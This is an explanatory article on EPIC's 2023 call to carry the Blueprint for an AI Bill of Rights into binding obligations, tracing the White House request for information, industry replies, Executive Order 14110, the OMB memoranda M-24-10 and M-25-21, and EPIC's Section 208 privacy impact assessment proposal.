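# EPIC's 2023 call to make the AI Bill of Rights binding

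## The Blueprint, the White House's questions and EPIC's answer

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a US government white paper from October 2022 that has no legal force. It sets out five protections that people should have when automated systems help to decide things about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. In July 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research centre in Washington, urged the White House to carry the Blueprint forward into a planned national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). EPIC added that voluntary frameworks would not be enough by themselves and that organisations building and using AI also needed legal obligations. Describing this as a call for a binding AI Bill of Rights reflects EPIC's general position more closely than its wording.

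### A white paper without legal force

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president, released the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. OSTP had spent a year gathering views through panels, public listening sessions and a formal call for comments.

OSTP drew the scope widely. An "automated system" is any software or process that uses computation to make or aid decisions, so a simple statistical score counts as much as a neural network does. The system falls within the Blueprint if it could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities (housing, credit, employment) or their access to critical services such as healthcare. For systems of that kind OSTP laid down five principles, each with a long list of expectations. One from each gives the flavour:

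1. Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before deployment, and the possible results of testing should include not deploying it.
2. Algorithmic discrimination protections: an independent evaluator should report in plain language on the system's effects, including any disparities between groups, and the report should be public whenever possible.
3. Data privacy: a system should collect only the data strictly necessary for the specific context, a rule that privacy lawyers call data minimisation.
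4. Notice and explanation: people should know how and why a system produced an outcome that affects them, even when the system was only one input to the decision.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put things right when the system fails or they want to contest its decision.

Three OSTP officials, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), announced the Blueprint's release in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They presented it as something everyone could use. Managers of AI projects could use it as a checklist, and parents could use it as a set of questions for their children's school. The officials added that policymakers could "codify these measures into law".

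Nobody had to comply with the Blueprint. In a disclaimer on the second page, OSTP stated that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change the meaning of any statute or regulation, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The principles also do not restrict anything a government agency may already lawfully do, including in policing, national security and intelligence work. OSTP explained that a police force, for example, might need to withhold notice of a system to protect its sources and methods. This is a large exception, since some of OSTP's own examples of harm came from policing, including an algorithm that kept sending officers back to neighbourhoods they already visited regularly, even where crime was not highest.

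Despite the disclaimer, OSTP pointed out that civil-rights statutes, constitutional limits on searches and safety rules for medical devices already required some of the protections in the five principles. Others would need new laws or policies. OSTP did not sort its expectations into those groups, so a reader cannot tell from the Blueprint alone which ones a company may lawfully ignore.

EPIC, founded in 1994, works on privacy and civil liberties through research, advocacy and lawsuits. In November 2021, while the Blueprint was in preparation, it hosted a panel on criminal justice jointly with OSTP. In EPIC's response on publication day, *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022), executive director Alan Butler called the principles "a significant step" but said that the White House now had to "build the framework" to put them into practice and make sure that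 the federal government's own systems met them. A week later, EPIC's counsel Ben Winters went through the text in more detail in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*. Winters (2022) quoted the part of the disclaimer that denies any enforceable right, listed the expectations worth keeping, and promised that EPIC would keep pushing for laws to secure them. So EPIC wanted legislation well before the White House asked for its views on a strategy.

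### The request for information

The following spring, the White House asked for public comments to inform the National AI Strategy it was developing. OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is dated May 23, 2023 and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, three days later. Anyone could submit one response of up to ten pages by 5 p.m. on July 7.

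OSTP asked 29 questions, covering rights, national security, equity, democracy, jobs and the government's own services, with the last inviting any other comment. Two of the early questions were close to EPIC's own concerns. In Question 2, OSTP asked how best to use the Blueprint together with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. In Question 3, it asked whether "voluntary or mandatory oversight" would help to reduce risk, so it had raised the possibility of compulsion before EPIC wrote its answer.

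According to Axios' *White House pushes forward on responsible AI* (2023), the eventual National AI Strategy was to combine public input with the administration's own projects. It seems never to have appeared. By September 2023, OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, was already describing a different route. In *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023), she told a House subcommittee that the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, while the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose memoranda federal agencies must follow, drafted guidance on the government's use of AI. She mentioned a national strategic plan for AI research and development, which is a separate document, but not the National AI Strategy.

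The most likely explanation is that the executive order replaced the strategy. Nextgov's *Biden administration angles to 'lead the world' with upcoming AI policy* (2023) reported that the forthcoming order would establish a national strategy, and President Biden signed it, as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on October 30. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) measured the administration's progress from that order. There is no sign of a formal decision to drop the strategy. President Trump later rescinded the order, as the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) traces that plan to an order Trump issued in January 2025, so it is not a delayed version of the Biden strategy.

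EPIC wrote its advice for a document that was apparently never finished, so any influence the advice had would have to be in the executive order or the guidance to agencies.

### What EPIC sent

EPIC filed on the last day and used all ten pages allowed. Winters, by then senior counsel, signed the *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) with Grant Fergusson, an Equal Justice Works Fellow at EPIC. They began by praising OSTP's "fantastic work" on the Blueprint. They asked OSTP to "carry the Blueprint forward" and the government to put risks and rights at the centre of its approach, ahead of any "aggressive adoption" of automated decision-making.

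Winters and Fergusson then mostly quote the Blueprint, picking out seven passages for the strategy to incorporate. Two are about safe and effective systems and cover testing before deployment and independent evaluation with published results. One sets out the expectation of a public algorithmic impact assessment. Two come from the privacy principle and cover data minimisation and closer oversight of surveillance systems. The last two deal with explanations. They took nothing from the fifth principle, on human alternatives.

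They gave no reason for leaving out the right to opt out and the right to reach a human being. The omission is weak evidence that they rejected these rights, because they offered the seven passages only as highlights. All seven had already appeared in the longer list that Winters drew up in October 2022, which also lacked both rights. Most of the seven describe work that an organisation must do and document, such as testing, evaluation, assessment and reporting, and an outside auditor can check this work. It is harder to audit whether somebody had a fair chance to talk to a person, though that may matter more than any of the paperwork to a claimant whose benefits have stopped.

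The next list is much longer, filling more than two of the ten pages with 28 practices from the NIST framework and its companion Playbook, which suggests ways to carry the framework out. Some are organisational, such as protecting whistleblowers who report serious problems with an AI system, or naming the people responsible for checking that risk management works. Others involve keeping a database of errors and negative impacts, another of changes to the system, and a record of the developer's reasons for trading one desirable property against another. Several deal with suppliers. An organisation should review third-party data and models for bias and security flaws, and should treat a supplier's obstruction of the review as a warning sign. EPIC did not rank the 28 practices or mark any as essential, which makes the list less useful to someone drafting a strategy. For example, it includes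 both encouraging a "safety-first mindset" and keeping the error database, though only the database would make much sense as a legal duty.

After the lists, EPIC began its own proposals with the government's conduct. It said federal agencies should "lead by example" as users, funders and evaluators of AI.

On use, EPIC's complaint was secrecy. A presidential order of December 2020, Executive Order 13960, had required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, and the inventories were incomplete. EPIC therefore wanted OSTP to build a public portal, perhaps within the existing AI.gov site, covering every AI system that a federal agency was developing, buying, using or even considering. Each entry would give at least:

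- the intended use, and other uses that one could reasonably foresee;
- the carbon footprint of developing and running the system;
- an assessment of its benefits and costs to the public;
- its inputs and logic;
- detailed policies on use and data management, including how the agency collects, processes, secures and disposes of the data;
- the types of output it generates;
- whether anyone could use those outputs later for a purpose not yet stated;
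- yearly validation studies, which test whether the system still works.

This is the most concrete idea in the submission, and the public would have learned a good deal from it. But agencies had failed to complete a simpler inventory under a presidential order, and EPIC did not explain what would make them complete a more demanding one for OSTP, an advisory office. It also did not address difficult cases, such as classified systems and commercial software whose vendor treats the logic as a trade secret.

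After Senator Ron Wyden made inquiries in 2021, the Department of Justice disclosed that it had no records of which of its grants had paid for predictive policing tools, which forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. EPIC based its argument about funding on this admission. It wanted high standards for any system that federal money pays for, including compliance with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, and wanted research money to shift towards evaluation, safety and the question of when an automated tool is appropriate. EPIC also wanted the government to train and hire people who can audit algorithms. One model was a fellowship scheme run jointly by NIST and the council of federal chief information officers, with marking criteria taken from the NIST framework. The auditors' skills would also help agencies investigate private companies.

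The second part, two short paragraphs headed "Guide Agencies to Regulate", proposes no particular rule despite its heading. EPIC wanted OSTP to tell agencies to use their investigatory powers to find out how the industries they oversee use automated systems, and wanted the agencies to publish the results in clear tables. It also wanted OSTP to advise enforcement agencies on algorithmic bias, sector by sector. EPIC insisted that the published material "should not exempt law enforcement agencies", and so disagreed with the Blueprint, whose disclaimer allows for police secrecy.

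### Regulatory obligations

In the third part, EPIC answered 14 of the 29 questions in three batches, the first of which is about risk. EPIC argued that a simple cost-benefit analysis will favour private developers, because they can count the economic gains from AI, while many of the harms fall on other people and are hard to quantify. It named nine kinds of risk, including misinformation, fraud, climate damage and weakened competition, and referred OSTP to EPIC's May 2023 report, *Generating Harms*, for details.

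The call for a binding Bill of Rights is shorthand for a passage in the second batch. EPIC called the Blueprint and the NIST framework a valuable foundation, but wrote that voluntary frameworks "are not sufficient, by themselves", because companies profit from moving fast. It said that those that develop and use AI need "regulatory obligations" and specific guidance on what will bring them costs or legal liability. These obligations would include minimum testing and evaluation, regular impact assessments, transparency requirements, and restrictions on where data comes from and how companies use it. Bodies such as the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce them against private companies. OMB could apply them to federal agencies through the privacy impact assessments that agencies must already complete.

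EPIC's last proposals also concern money. The federal government pays for much of the AI that state governments use, and EPIC proposed that vendors be required to supply regular audits and impact assessments, and meet conditions on transparency and data, before they receive federal funds. These requirements would bind only vendors that want federal money, but that may include most of the important firms in public benefits software.

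EPIC's ten-page answer asked for a strategy that included the "essential elements" of two documents and, separately, for legal duties. It did not use the word "binding" or ask Congress or the president to enact the Blueprint as a whole. The four duties it named correspond fairly well to the Blueprint's first four principles, but none corresponds to the fifth. EPIC went further than OSTP in one respect: it wrote that the law must prohibit systems that fail minimum standards of accuracy, safety and non-discrimination, whereas under the Blueprint withdrawing a bad system is only a possible outcome of testing. EPIC did not say what those minimums should be. In its announcement that day, EPIC (2023) put "Harms and Regulation" in the headline and mentioned the Blueprint in the body, alongside the NIST framework, as an existing text to draw on.

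Other groups did explicitly ask for the Blueprint to become binding. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, answered the same request on the same day. A revised version of its answer, *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner, 2023), called for a strategy to make the Blueprint "binding U.S. law". Its detailed proposals were narrower. They were an executive order to impose the Blueprint on federal agencies and a statute to write two of the Blueprint's five principles into law, with a regulator to enforce them. In September the Center for American Progress (2023) and dozens of allied organisations wrote to President Biden asking him to require federal agencies, contractors and grantees to follow the whole Blueprint, with no exemption for the police or the national security services. EPIC is not among the signatories, but that hardly proves it disagreed, since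 Winters had promised a year earlier to press for laws covering the Blueprint's protections "and many more".

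## Whether and how the Blueprint could be made binding

A rule is binding when it imposes a duty on someone and someone else can enforce it. A call to make the Blueprint binding leaves open who would have the duty, which legal instrument would create it, and who would act on a breach. Most of the groups that used the word "binding" in 2023 wanted to bind federal agencies. EPIC also wanted legal duties for companies, which are harder to create.

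| Instrument | Whom it can bind | Who enforces it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Companies, agencies and individuals | Regulators and courts | Congress |
| Agency regulation | Companies, within the powers Congress gave the agency | The agency and the courts | The agency, by making a new rule |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | The White House | Any later president |
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies | OMB | OMB |
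| Condition on federal money | Whoever accepts the contract or grant | The agency that pays | The agency, for future awards |

Only a statute, or a regulation authorized by one, can place a general duty on private companies. A president who wants to bind them by executive order must use a power Congress has already granted or write the duty into government contracts.

As an advisory office, OSTP has no general power to regulate companies. EPIC mostly accounted for this by leaving enforcement to agencies with legal powers, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and asking OSTP to help standardise what they would enforce. But it also wanted OSTP to "instruct" agencies to investigate, and the force of such an instruction would depend on the president's backing.

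### EPIC's case against relying on voluntary frameworks

EPIC argued that companies gain profit and market power by releasing AI quickly, while much of the harm falls on other people and is hard to price. A voluntary framework leaves that incentive in place, so EPIC concluded that the four duties it named, from testing to limits on data, had to be compulsory. Three business associations that answered the same request for information disputed much of this reasoning but conceded more than one might expect.

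To illustrate the incentive, EPIC pointed to the race between companies like Google and Microsoft to add generative AI to their products in early 2023. It said the rollout had caused "serious, widespread harms" to privacy, consumers, intellectual property and the environment. The evidence in its footnotes does not fully support this claim. EPIC cited a news report about a lawsuit against OpenAI, a post on the FTC's business blog, a congressional research paper on copyright and an article on AI and the climate. The lawsuit is an accusation rather than proof of harm, and the copyright paper surveys the law without showing that anyone broke it.

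EPIC gave a better example in its passage on federal grants. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had a predictive policing tool built with federal funds. According to the newspaper investigation that EPIC cited, officers used it to monitor and harass families, even when the officers admitted that their targets had broken no law and that the tool only predicted they would. The sheriff's office was the customer, so the families could not avoid the tool by choosing another provider.

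The strength of the main objection to EPIC's premise depends on whether a system's customer is also the person harmed by its mistakes. In *Request for Information on National AI Strategy* (2023), the Software & Information Industry Association argued that its members already had a reason to govern AI well, because accurate systems with little bias "will be most useful to governments, businesses, and consumers". This is a fair point about tools whose buyers suffer from the mistakes, since a company that buys bad sales forecasts will stop buying them. The argument is weak for tenant screening, because a landlord who turns away a reliable applicant usually has another one waiting and never learns of the error. EPIC's premise is strongest for systems that one party buys to judge another, which include many of the systems within the Blueprint's scope.

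EPIC offered little evidence that voluntary frameworks fail. It cited its own earlier comments to the FTC and Luke Munn's article "The Uselessness of AI Ethics". The NIST framework was less than six months old, so nobody could yet know how companies would respond to it. EPIC also allowed that some companies may want to act responsibly but "do not know what is required". Clearer guidance might solve that problem without any new duty, but it would do little about companies that understand the guidance and find it cheaper to ignore.

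Business groups replied that binding rules have drawbacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Request for Information, Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023) that flexible, voluntary approaches "stay ahead of rules and regulations that may quickly become outdated". This is true of technical thresholds. When President Biden later issued an executive order setting a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations for training a model, he also told the Secretary of Commerce to keep the figure up to date. A duty to test a system before using it, and to publish the results, becomes outdated much more slowly because it need not specify the tests. SIIA added that vague or overbroad rules would stop small firms from competing with large ones. EPIC only partly answered this by arguing that specific guidance would reduce the cost and guesswork of complying.

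The two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggests on whether any duties should be compulsory. BSA is an association of business software companies that includes Microsoft, one of the firms EPIC had singled out. Its *Comments on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request* (2023) supported legislation to require impact assessments from organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Developers would document a system's purpose, its known limitations, its training data and how they had evaluated it before sale. Organisations using the system would document their own purpose, the notices they give to people it affects, and their monitoring. But BSA described the broader risk frameworks, including NIST's, as "appropriately voluntary".

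SIIA preferred voluntary measures for most systems and wanted each sector's agency to set firmer requirements for high-risk ones. It gave the most praise to the model used by the Food and Drug Administration, which must authorise AI-enabled medical devices before anyone can market them. EPIC had not asked for government approval before release, so SIIA was endorsing something stricter in this one area. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce conceded the least. It said certification might suit higher-risk uses, but the developer's certificate would only explain the standards it holds itself to.

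The remaining disagreement was about whether outsiders would see companies' assessments and which systems the rules would cover. BSA wanted companies to keep records of their assessments, but did not propose that they publish them or let an outsider check them. Without publication or an outside check, a regulator may learn about a bad assessment only after the harm has happened. EPIC set no risk threshold, so its demands would apply even to software that filters background noise out of video calls, BSA's example of a harmless use. BSA was right about this, and EPIC could have borrowed the Blueprint's narrower scope.

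EPIC's most demanding requirement was that AI systems be "provably accurate, effective, and unbiased", both before and during use. No regulator could apply this as written. Testers estimate a system's accuracy rate on particular people at a particular time, so a good result does not prove that the system will work on next year's applicants. The "unbiased" requirement is even harder to apply, because reasonable measures of bias can conflict.

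Suppose a state uses software to flag fraudulent benefit claims. In one group of 1,000 claimants, 100 are committing fraud, and in another group of 1,000, only 20 are. The software catches 80% of the fraud in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group are guilty. On both measures it treats the groups alike. But it flags 80 of the 900 honest claimants in the first group (8.9%) and 16 of the 980 in the second (1.6%), so an honest person in the first group is more than five times as likely to be flagged. As long as the fraud rates differ, no adjustment can close this gap while keeping the other two measures equal, unless the software makes no false accusations, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality the law requires.

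EPIC's fallback, the ban on systems that fail to meet minimum standards, is more practical. A regulator could apply it after choosing a measure, a threshold, a test population and an independent tester for each type of system.

### Competing routes in 2023

Other campaigners focused on the government's own AI, where the president could act without Congress. On June 13, 2023, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and more than 60 other organisations sent the White House a letter titled *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the administration to make the Blueprint binding through OMB guidance, which was already in preparation. They wanted it to require agencies to take the steps in the Blueprint for every automated system the government develops, uses, buys or otherwise funds.

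Seven weeks later, on August 3, eight of the same organisations and the NAACP, a civil-rights association, told President Biden in a letter that OMB guidance alone was "not sufficient" (Center for American Progress, 2023). They asked instead for an executive order, with OMB supplying detailed instructions under it. They probably changed their request because the administration had announced in July that it was preparing such an order, which would be more powerful than guidance alone.

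The nine groups wanted the order to cover contractors and grantees as well as agencies, with no part of the federal government exempt. Agencies would submit plans within 90 days and comply fully within a year, and a White House council would coordinate the work. State and local police forces that bought automated systems with federal grants would also have to comply. A president can use an executive order to start all of this at once and to direct agencies to write new regulations. However, an order is no more durable than a memorandum, because the next president can revoke it on the first day in office.

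On September 5 the Center for American Progress sent a shorter version of the same demands with a much longer list of signatories. Axios reported that industry groups objected that a binding Blueprint would be overly burdensome and harm competition. Any direct burden would have fallen mostly on firms that sell to the government or take its grants, since the letter did not ask the president to impose the Blueprint on everyone else.

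EPIC's name is on none of the three letters. Besides regulation, it proposed reaching vendors by attaching conditions to federal money. EPIC noted that by June 2023 the Department of Labor had made $1.6 billion in pandemic relief funds available to help states modernise their IT systems and prevent identity fraud. It said much of this money went on buying and maintaining AI, but gave no breakdown and cited only its own earlier work.

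Conditions on federal grants can apply to state agencies, which an order addressed to the federal government cannot do, but they have limits that EPIC did not discuss. A federal agency can impose only the conditions that the law authorizing the grant allows, and adding new ones after a state has accepted the money is difficult. The usual penalty is to withhold funds, and withholding them from a state benefits system may hurt the claimants the condition was meant to protect.

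### The executive order and the first OMB memorandum

Executive Order 14110 did not make the Blueprint binding as a whole. In the order, the White House told OMB to require minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework:

- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of data;
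- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts (unequal effects on different groups) and algorithmic discrimination;
- giving notice that AI is in use;
- monitoring and evaluating systems after deployment;
- offering human consideration and remedies when AI contributes to an adverse decision.

The last of these comes from the Blueprint's fifth principle, which EPIC had left out. The campaigners got an executive order from Biden, but it applied the Blueprint's protections through OMB, the route they had called insufficient. It also exempted AI that is part of a national security system.

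The order bound some companies, though not to the Blueprint. Biden used the Defense Production Act, an existing statute, to have the Secretary of Commerce require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training plans, their protection of the finished models and the results of safety tests. Companies could meet this requirement without telling the public anything, and it did not cover the simple scoring systems that decide many benefit claims and job applications.

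OMB's director issued the guidance, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to apply the minimum practices to AI that affected rights or safety, or stop using it. An agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. It had to test the system under realistic conditions, have officials who had not helped develop it review the results, then monitor the system and reassess it at least once a year. If the tests did not show that the system would deliver its benefits with its risks sufficiently reduced, the agency "should not use the AI". This standard is far easier to apply than "provably accurate", but the agency that wants the system also judges whether it meets the standard.

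Young allowed several exceptions. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the practices, and other agencies could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. But the officer was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which made them a poor choice to decide when to waive safeguards.

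In other respects the memorandum went further than the order. Biden had left out independent regulatory agencies, but Young included them, using the broader definition of an agency in two AI statutes. The memorandum also covered federal police when they used AI for enforcement, which gave the coalition part of what it wanted on policing. For grants and other federal assistance, Young only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting criteria, so EPIC's proposal for state systems remained optional.

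Young mentioned the Blueprint only as one of several sources of additional practices that agencies were "encouraged" to adopt. She also stated that the memorandum created no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system could complain to the agency but could not sue based on the memorandum.

### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The memorandum remained in effect until April 3, when OMB's new director replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on the subject, the supposedly weaker memorandum had a firmer legal basis than the order, although OMB could still rewrite most of its content.

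Vought rewrote less than the change of tone suggests. ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government’s Use of AI* (2025) quoted the White House's boast of removing "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and noted that a single "high-impact" category had replaced the earlier tiers. The trade publication MeriTalk judged that the memorandum "closely follows" the Biden guidance, and this is right about its structure. For high-impact AI, agencies must still:

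- test systems before deployment;
- complete impact assessments, including a review by someone in the agency who did not work on development;
- monitor systems for adverse effects;
- train the people who operate them;
- provide human oversight;
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- take feedback from users and the public.

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The grounds for a waiver are the same as before.

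The protections lost were mostly those closest to the Blueprint. Vought included no separate duty to tell people that AI is in use or to assess disparate impacts, both of which Biden's order had listed. Agencies must instead describe how they will mitigate expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination", which may leave out unequal effects that break no law. Small, temporary pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Young had referred agencies to the Blueprint for further ideas, but Vought referred them to two of Trump's executive orders.

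Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. There seems to be no reliable government-wide count of how many did. Agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI systems and summaries of their waivers. Readers can learn from these what an agency has exempted, but not whether its assessments were any good. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, found that adding AI guidance to ordinary purchasing rules can also leave agencies and vendors unsure when to carry out the assessments.

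In September 2025, OSTP asked the public for examples of federal laws and rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development and use of AI. EPIC, which had praised OSTP two years earlier, replied in October that the office should withdraw "this dangerous inquiry". It objected that OSTP had asked only which protections to remove and not which were missing. It also argued, as it had not in 2023, that deregulation punishes companies that spent money complying with the law and rewards those that took shortcuts. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that rules harm competition, but it applies only where rules already exist, and EPIC itself held that AI had few.

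No federal statute yet imposes the full set of duties EPIC called for on companies in general. Colorado came closest among the states in 2024, when it passed a law requiring impact assessments and notices for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and housing. In 2025 its legislators postponed the start date. Narrower laws have taken effect elsewhere. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks.

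## Privacy protection and the use of impact assessments

EPIC took two privacy passages from the Blueprint. The first combines data minimisation with privacy protection by default, so that people don't have to ask for it, and adds that data collection should match what they would reasonably expect. The second calls for heightened oversight of surveillance systems, including assessment of their potential harms before and throughout their use.

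Data minimisation forbids an organisation to collect data it does not strictly need, whereas a duty to carry out an impact assessment lets it collect what it likes, as long as it first examines the risks and, usually, publishes its findings. If a benefits agency wanted claimants' location histories to help it detect fraud, a strict minimisation rule could stop it, while a duty to assess would only make it explain its decision. Minimisation protects people better but is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what is "necessary", and almost any extra data might slightly improve a prediction.

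Minimisation can also conflict with testing, which EPIC wanted too. To find out whether a system treats racial groups differently, a tester usually needs to know people's race, even if the system does not use that information. A panel of 12 experts, one of them from EPIC, raised a similar concern with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the panel warned that it is hard to evaluate an AI model without collecting sensitive information and perhaps exposing it. EPIC did not discuss the problem in its submission, but one solution is to let testers hold such data separately and use it only for testing.

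Federal agencies already have a looser version of the limit. OMB told them in Circular A-130, its 2016 policy on managing information, to restrict identifiable data to what is "legally authorized, relevant, and reasonably deemed necessary". EPIC cited this rule in *Integrating AI Requirements Into Section 208 Privacy Impact Assessments* (2023), a memorandum that set out its most specific legal proposal. The proposal was mainly about assessments and would have bound only federal agencies.

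### The argument from Section 208

EPIC had sketched the idea in its July submission and promised more detail. It sent the memorandum to the White House and OMB on August 8, 2023. In it, EPIC argued that OMB could make agencies test and report on their AI without waiting for Congress, because Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 already gave it the power. The argument has four steps:

1. Section 208 requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or procures information technology that collects, maintains or disseminates data in identifiable form.
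2. "Information technology" includes AI. The definition comes from another statute, the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, and covers systems used for the automatic storage, analysis or evaluation of data. It expressly includes software and services, so a tool that a vendor runs for an agency counts as well.
3. OMB decides what an assessment must contain. Congress set seven minimum topics: what data the agency will collect, why, how it will use the data, with whom it will share them, what notice or chance to consent people will get, how it will secure the data, and whether it is creating a formal system of records under the Privacy Act. OMB can add others.
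4. OMB can also require assessments of systems that agencies already use, if its director thinks this appropriate.

The second step is sound, and many agencies had accepted it before EPIC's 2023 call. GAO surveyed 24 large agencies for an audit published in September 2022, and 16 said their assessment procedures were flexible enough to cover new technologies such as AI.

EPIC made a weaker argument that putting an existing AI system to a new use could count as a "new collection of information", which also triggers an assessment. GAO explains that this trigger applies only when an agency puts the same questions or reporting requirements to ten or more people. Running new software on records the agency already holds does not obviously qualify. But EPIC did not need this argument, since the fourth step would let OMB cover existing systems anyway.

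EPIC wanted OMB to say explicitly that buying or using AI to handle personal data requires an assessment, and to copy parts of the NIST framework into its guidance. It then proposed three requirements specific to AI:

1. **Extra reporting.** An agency would describe the decision that the system makes or supports, and the system's part in it. It would also report the research behind the claimed benefits, the uses for which the system is unsuitable, its inputs and logic, the data used to train and test it, and any test results.
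2. **Regular testing.** Agencies would look for errors, bias, security weaknesses and privacy risks. Where relevant, they would check whether the training data were representative and whether the system was becoming less accurate.
3. **A risk threshold.** Agencies would share a common limit on privacy risk, and none could use a system that posed an excessive risk to people's privacy or data security.

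EPIC named two kinds of system it considered excessively risky, emotion recognition and one-to-many facial recognition. Emotion recognition systems try to infer what people feel, for example from their faces or voices. One-to-many facial recognition compares a face with a whole database to identify someone, while the one-to-one check that unlocks a phone only tests whether the face belongs to the owner.

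### A fraud-detection system under both sets of rules

A federal benefits agency might buy a fraud-detection service from a private vendor. The agency would send the vendor each claimant's name, address and bank details. The vendor would compare them with its own commercial data and return a score from 0 to 100, and the agency would delay payment on any claim that scored above 80.

Section 208 already applies, because the agency is procuring software that handles identifiable data. Before signing the contract, the agency must write an assessment covering the seven topics. Under Circular A-130 it must also analyse the privacy risks, consider ways to reduce them, and update the document when the risks change. A claimant who found the assessment online would learn that the agency shares bank details with a contractor to detect fraud, but might not learn which contractor, since agencies usually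 leave out the name. None of the seven topics requires the agency to disclose how often the score is wrong.

Under EPIC's reporting requirement, the agency would have to disclose that a high score delays payment, what data the vendor trained the software on, and what evidence shows that it works. The testing requirement would add information about mistakes. Suppose 60 of every 100 delayed claims turn out to be fraudulent in the first year, but fraudsters then change their methods and the figure falls to 30 in the second. The number of honest people waiting for their money has risen from 40 to 70 in every 100 delayed claims. Regular testing should reveal this decline, and the agency would have to report it.

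But the agency might not have to stop using the software. EPIC's threshold concerned privacy and data security, so it would clearly apply if the vendor mixed claimants' bank details into a database it sells. It is less clear whether the threshold would apply to a system that keeps data safe but makes too many false accusations. EPIC argued elsewhere in the memorandum that wrong inferences about people can be privacy harms, and OMB could have adopted that view. Otherwise, the agency could publish a poor test result and keep using the software.

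### What Section 208 can support

The threshold is also the hardest of the three requirements to justify legally. A power to decide what goes into an assessment covers adding questions and probably requiring tests to answer them. It does not obviously cover banning systems with poor assessment results, and EPIC gave no separate argument for such a ban.

EPIC later weakened its case further by observing that privacy impact assessments are modeled on the environmental impact statements required by a 1970 statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the statute forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has properly studied the damage may still go ahead, even if doing so is unwise. A court could easily read Section 208 the same way.

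OMB could use other powers to impose a ban. Its 2024 memorandum on AI relied on other statutes to tell agencies to stop using systems that did not meet its minimum practices. The threshold would have been safer in a document of that kind. EPIC conceded that assessments "are not a full regulatory solution" and that the government also needed explicit prohibitions.

A risk threshold would also have been difficult to set. EPIC wanted to base it on the NIST framework, but NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. In 2022, GAO found that 14 of 24 agencies had no complete strategy for managing privacy risk, including a decision about how much to accept. A simple list of banned uses would have worked better for the two technologies EPIC had already judged too dangerous.

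Section 208 also does not require an assessment for AI that uses no identifiable data. Police software that forecasts crime from the number of offences reported on each street, for example, may need no names and so would not need an assessment. The forecasts may still bring more police to those streets, and the Blueprint would cover the software because it could affect residents' rights. The gap is smaller for systems that judge individuals, since an agency cannot score a claimant without the claimant's data. The line between anonymous and identifiable data is also becoming less clear, because AI can combine supposedly anonymous datasets and work out whom they describe.

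### Whether agencies would comply

EPIC's proposal relied on a duty that agencies often neglect, and much of the evidence for this comes from EPIC. In comments to OMB in April 2024, EPIC (2024) described these cases:

- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran a programme for monitoring immigrants outside detention for nearly 20 years without a dedicated assessment. The programme used GPS ankle monitors and phone apps with facial recognition. ICE maintained that an older assessment of a different system covered it.
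- The Postal Inspection Service used facial recognition and social media monitoring in a covert programme that tracked protests, and produced no assessment of it. The public learned of the programme from a leak to a journalist.
- The FBI told the Senate in 2012 that it would update its assessment of facial recognition. EPIC sued in 2015 for the bureau's unpublished assessments and received hundreds of pages, but no assessment of facial recognition, drones or licence plate readers.

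The FBI case is weaker evidence than the other two, because failing to obtain a document does not prove that nobody wrote it. All three cases come from surveillance and law enforcement, where one would expect the most secrecy, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary benefits agency behaves.

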